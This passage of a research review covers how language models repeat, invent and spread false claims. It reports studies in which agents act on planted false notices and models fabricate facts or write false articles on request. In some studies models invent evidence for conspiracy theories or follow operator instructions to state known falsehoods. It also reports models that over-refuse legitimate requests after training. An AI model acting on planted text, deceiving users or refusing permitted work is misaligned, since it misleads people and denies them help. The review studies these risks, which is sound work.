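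Warnings also don't work on every model. The warning that Han and colleagues tested helped GPT-4o far more than it helped open models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) studied whether prompts can make three small models decline to answer. When the models did answer after a misleading passage, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted name and only 4.3% were correct.

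*When Helpfulness Backfires* had more success with specific prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o at first complied with all 50 requests that treated two names for one drug as different medicines. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and cued them to recall the relevant facts, each rejected 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B also began to refuse, but it refused 33 of the 50 requests without giving the right reason. The paper notes that such cues don't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact will expose the error.

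### Fine-tuning on refusals

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with a refusal and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. The refusal was always the same sentence, and the models trained only on the replies, not on the text of the notices. A control version received the same amount of training on genuine notices alone. The table gives results in percent on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests, with the figures for the trained models averaged over three runs.

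| Test | Harmful: original | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained to refuse | Legitimate: original | Legitimate: control | Legitimate: trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

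Training with the rating step protected models far better than a prompt did, and Llama still did almost all of its legitimate work. In the control, training a model only to carry out genuine requests also made it more likely to carry out harmful ones. Developers who fine-tune an assistant to use tools could weaken its defenses this way even if the training data contained no false text.

Without the rating step, the trained models lost much of their protection, although their training conversations had never included that step. Llama then still acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and its results varied so much between runs that the 95% interval for the difference from the control ran from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. For Gemma, the loss of legitimate work disappeared too. The rating question seems to have made the trained models more cautious in general, beyond whatever they learned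 about false notices. Adding a prebunk to the trained models reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but lowered legitimate ones to 76.0% and 71.6%. The training and the test used the same four tools, so the protection may not carry over to new ones.

### Model immunization

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a broader version called model immunization. It adds a small number of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction, to ordinary fine-tuning data. In their experiments, they added 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, taken from fact-checkers, to 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers. They recommend that the false claims make up 5–10% of training tokens, though the 5% in their main experiment matches the share of examples (1,611 of 32,220).

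Across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The share of 200 held-out false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by half a point. In one model, Mistral-7B, larger doses brought diminishing gains.

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
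| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The comparison is with the original models, not with a control model trained only on the ordinary questions, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself. Extra training is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the rejection rate kept rising with the dose. The improvement also extended to subjects outside the training data. After training on health claims alone, the rejection rate was 84.2% for health, 68.5% for science and 61.8% for politics. The original models had rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed set.

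A more serious gap is that Raza and colleagues did not test whether the models now reject true claims as well. All the fact-checked claims in the training data were false, so a model could fit them perfectly by learning to reject every claim. The higher TruthfulQA score doesn't rule this out, because its questions target popular misconceptions and a habit of denial would also help there. MMLU doesn't test for this habit either. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and give the example of a model that refuses to discuss vaccines at all. Adding 200 true claims in the same style to the test would have shown how selective the models were.

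A related experiment in *When Helpfulness Backfires* suggests this worry is realistic. After fine-tuning on 300 illogical requests about drugs, GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 such requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training data, up from 12. Llama3-8B rejected 99, up from 30. But after fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. *When Helpfulness Backfires* concludes that training did not cause over-rejection, since the models explained their refusals and their benchmark scores held up. Refusing a quarter or more of logical requests still looks like a substantial drawback, though 20 requests are too few to measure the refusal rate well.

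Slocum and colleagues found that models still absorbed plausible claims from documents openly labeled as false, so a label alone would not be enough. Immunization should be safer because it trains the model to produce the correction. But a model that rejects a claim when asked about it may still make poor decisions. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, a corrected model gave the right capitals but still failed the game that depended on them.

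### Training on good and bad advice together

The most promising way to avoid blanket distrust is to train a model on cases where it should change its answer as well as cases where it shouldn't. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models debate trivia questions, generating several replies at each turn. They scored every reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later, and trained models to prefer higher-scoring replies. The training set gave equal weight to resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

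With this balanced training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation on 22.7% of the Farm questions, somewhat more often than the model trained only to resist. But it kept a right answer under pressure 80.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before training, and accepted a correction 68.7% of the time, up from 61.5%. Training only to resist had lowered both of these rates.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, extended the idea to hints in the prompt. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, each posed with no hint, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with an irrelevant hint. Misleading hints still overturned some of the answers that recent leading models got right unaided: 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

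They then trained two small models to prefer a correct response over a misled one. One version used only misleading hints, and the other used all four conditions equally. These are the accuracy results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent.

| Version | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
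| Trained on all four conditions | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 |

After training on misleading hints only, the model did 14.5 points worse with a correct hint than with none. Ignoring hints would have left its accuracy unchanged, so it had apparently learned to go against them. The balanced version resisted misleading hints equally well and still gained 8 points from correct ones. The second model, Qwen3-4B, had no such drop, so training on one kind of hint doesn't always backfire. Sun and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between the methods are unreliable. When hints were misleading, a simple warning without any training came within about a point of balanced training in both models.

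Balanced training still doesn't give a model a way to check facts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what made a trained 8-billion-weight model switch answers, and found that the probabilities it already gave the two answers predicted its choice about 96% of the time. It adopted whichever answer it found more plausible. That works for trivia, where plausible answers are often right, but it offers little protection against false news about events after the model's training, or against a convincing notice that a university has closed. If a model has already learned a false claim from its training text, the same rule would presumably lead it to reject the correction.

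## How repetition compares with fabrication and persuasion

In the experiments described so far, the model got false claims from a prompt, a web page or training text. Models also invent falsehoods that nobody supplied, and people can use models to change other people's minds. These three risks have different causes and call for different checks, though discussions of AI and misinformation often treat them as one.

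| | Repetition | Fabrication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the falsehood comes from | A prompt, a web page or training text | The model's own guess | Either of these, though persuasion needs no falsehood |
| Whether anyone intends it | Sometimes | No | Usually, whoever instructs the model |
| What its frequency depends on | The wording of the prompt, the dose and the model | How much the model knows and how readily it declines to answer | How often people discuss the subject with a model |
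| How to detect it | Find the source and judge its reliability | Look for a source, or ask again and compare the answers | Read the model's instructions, or compare people's views before and after |
| Effect on people | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Large right after a conversation, much smaller months later |

### Invented and repeated claims

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of fabrication. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

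Le Chat, by contrast, cited a fake news site for the false story about the German chancellor's "doomsday plane". A reader who checks that story finds an article that agrees with the chatbot, and catches the error only by also discovering that the site is fake. A search for a source for the invented birthday, 15 June, will probably find nothing, which is a good reason to distrust the date. Looking for a source therefore catches inventions more easily than repeated claims. However, once people find the source of a repeated claim, they can block or correct it, which they can't do for an invented birthday.

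Asking a model the same question several times also exposes fabrications better than it exposes false claims learned from training data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes fabricated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across samples, because the model has no stable answer. A model that has learned a false claim from thousands of documents should give the same answer each time. Neither pattern always holds, since a model can fabricate the same plausible answer repeatedly, and one trained on conflicting accounts may alternate between them.

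### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues show that a model would fabricate even if every sentence in its training text were true. The model learns from pretraining what birthdays look like and how often people state one instead of admitting that they don't know. If a person's birthday is missing from the text, the model can't infer it from the rest. If it still produces dates for such people at the usual rate, most of them will be wrong.

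The formal argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Suppose this classifier gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ wrong on an even mix of true statements and random errors. Then the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

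$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is also small when errors greatly outnumber valid answers, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. So a pretrained model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones must also write many wrong ones.

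A related theorem links a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear constantly. Fabrication is thus most likely for facts that the training text rarely mentions, while a model must see many copies of a false claim in training to learn it.

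The theorems cover pretrained models, and later training reduces fabrication. To explain why it persists, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer cost $L$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right would gain from answering only when

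$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

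| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed at least a third of the wrong answers in every model and about two thirds in three of the four. But all four models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. With that change, the check improved every model's score.

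This is good evidence that common benchmarks penalize caution. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks cause the fabrication, because the experiment did not involve training a model under different grading. The check would also do little against repetition, since a model that has firmly learned a false claim will give the same false answer consistently.

### Fabrication rates in 2026

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

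$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

For Claude Fable 5.2, this rate is about 57% (12 of 21), although nearly four in five of its answers to the full set are correct. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, has the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate shows that a model tends to decline questions it can't answer, but it doesn't measure how many it answers correctly.

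Newer models don't always fabricate less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The same month, it found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Together, these figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Anthropic also describes Claude Opus 5 as more accurate than Opus 4.8 but slightly more prone to hallucination. Higher accuracy alongside more hallucination is what one would expect if models gain from guessing. The September figures are not comparable with the current ones, because the benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy.

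Comparing these rates with the susceptibility rates for repetition doesn't show which problem is bigger, because the two measures cover opposite sets of questions. The susceptibility rate covers only questions that a model answers correctly unaided, which the hallucination rate excludes. A wrong answer on the benchmark also isn't necessarily an invention, since the model may have learned the error from its training text.

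### Falsehoods written on request

People can also ask a model for an article that makes a false claim. The claim comes from the prompt, as in other cases of repetition, but the user wants the falsehood and usually plans to show it to someone else.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) built the GlobalLies dataset to measure how often models comply with requests to write false claims. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false, turned them into 440 requests such as "Write an article about two cases of Marburg Virus in [COUNTRY]", and translated each into eight languages. Native speakers then labeled whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article or refused.

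Llama and GPT-4o both refused most often in English, except that GPT-4o refused even more often in Igbo. Llama wrote 69% of the false articles about Nigeria when asked in English, 88% when asked in Urdu and all of them when asked in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the false articles about Cameroon when asked in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. Models see very little Igbo in training, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain why they refuse less often in most languages than in English.

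The regional differences in this first test are hard to interpret because each region had its own claims. A second test used the same templates for 195 countries, filling in the names of each country and of people and places from it. In English, Llama wrote 65.6% of the false articles about the United States and 65.2% of those about Australia, but 82.0% of those about Yemen and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Rates tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, the UN's measure of income, health and education. The correlation was −0.355, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries.

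Some of this compliance occurs because the model lacks the information to recognize a false claim. A model without web access cannot check whether two people in Eswatini recently caught Marburg virus, and it also wrote nearly all of the true articles that Khan and colleagues requested for comparison. Both models are also much less advanced than current ones.

Llama Guard 3, a program that screens prompts for harmful requests, also performed unevenly across languages, flagging 42.6% of the requests for false articles in English, 50.3% in Urdu and 9.1% in Igbo. Searching the web for support before writing reduced false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones, because the search often found too little about the country to confirm them. Warnings against false notices similarly prevented some legitimate work.

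### What one conversation can do

None of these rates measure the effect on readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single conversation can change people's minds. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

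The AI models moved agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something nonpolitical. Randomly chosen online workers moved it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

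The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's message length and typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ of 0.89 against 0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These last two findings are correlational, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to true or false claims.

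When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot,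 but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60%. Even so, lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, and a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a discussion devoted to the subject. On the study's finer scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, averaged over everyone in the group. If the unexposed 40% did not change, the average effect on the others was about 0.057, still far below the 0.36 for an open conversation.

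The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people answered the final questions right after it, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in the UK study, about 3 would remain after several months. This comparison is rough because the topics and measures differ, but it suggests that the lasting difference is much smaller than twentyfold.

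### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on false claims rather than on opinions such as support for basic income. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised and lowered belief by about as much as the version without safeguards.

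Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories worked nearly as well as before. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining 4.6-point increase is a problem for any defense based on fact-checking, because a model can mislead by selecting true statements and leaving out context.

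A later experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but ranking these three by their number of false claims would not have correctly ranked the size of their effects.

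Changes in belief did not fully carry over into behavior. The share of people who would publicly post in favor of a theory fell by 23.9 points after a model argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither rise was statistically significant. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

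### False memories

In an MIT experiment, a chatbot slipped falsehoods into conversations without arguing for a position, which is closer to ordinary repetition. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly more than the summary did.

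The same kind of false information thus did more harm in conversation than in a written passage. The groups were small, with about 36 people each if the researchers divided them evenly. The study also tested only memories of a single article, and misremembering a detail is easier than giving up a well-supported belief. Still, it shows that a falsehood can affect people without a persuasive argument, which the studies of persuasion can't show.

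### Where the risks combine

The risks combine most directly when a model invents evidence for a claim that somebody wants to spread. One participant in the conspiracy experiments was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. GPT-4o agreed and fabricated evidence for the claim. The participant's confidence rose to 99%, then fell to 10% after a correction.

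A chatbot's operator can also give the instruction. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that call for claims it can identify as false, if it rates them as low-harm. It also declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A user who sees a false statement from such a model can't tell whether the statement was a guess or a response to an instruction.

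Fabrication can lead to repetition when someone posts an article that contains an invented detail. A chatbot that later finds the article can repeat the detail and cite it. Checking whether a claim has a source works best against fabrication, but it no longer catches this claim because the article is now a source.

### From false output to changed belief

A rate of false output counts answers, and several things have to happen before an answer changes anyone's mind. As a rough model, let $q$ be the share of answers on a subject that contain the falsehood, $e$ the share of people who ask about it, $d$ the average immediate shift in belief among those who see the falsehood, and $k$ the fraction of that shift that lasts. The lasting change in average belief is then

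$$\Delta = q\,e\,d\,k$$

Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of its answers, 5% of the population asks about it, hearing it shifts a person's belief by 10 points, and 15% of that shift lasts. Average belief then changes by about 0.02 points. A claim repeated in only 3% of answers has the same effect if half the population asks about it. The 15% is close to a measured figure (Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of their AI's effect lasted), but the other numbers are invented. Chatbot audits measure only the repetition rate, $q$.

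The shift $d$ is especially uncertain for repetition. The large effects in the persuasion studies come from conversations with dozens of claims about one subject, while a chatbot that repeats a false story may do so in one sentence. Many audit prompts are also worded as if the falsehood were true. A real user who asked such a question would often believe the claim already, so the answer could only strengthen that belief.

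Serious harm can occur even when average belief changes little. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a model's answer is harmed even if nobody else sees the answer and the patient soon forgets it. An AI agent can send a payment because of a false notice without any person believing the notice.
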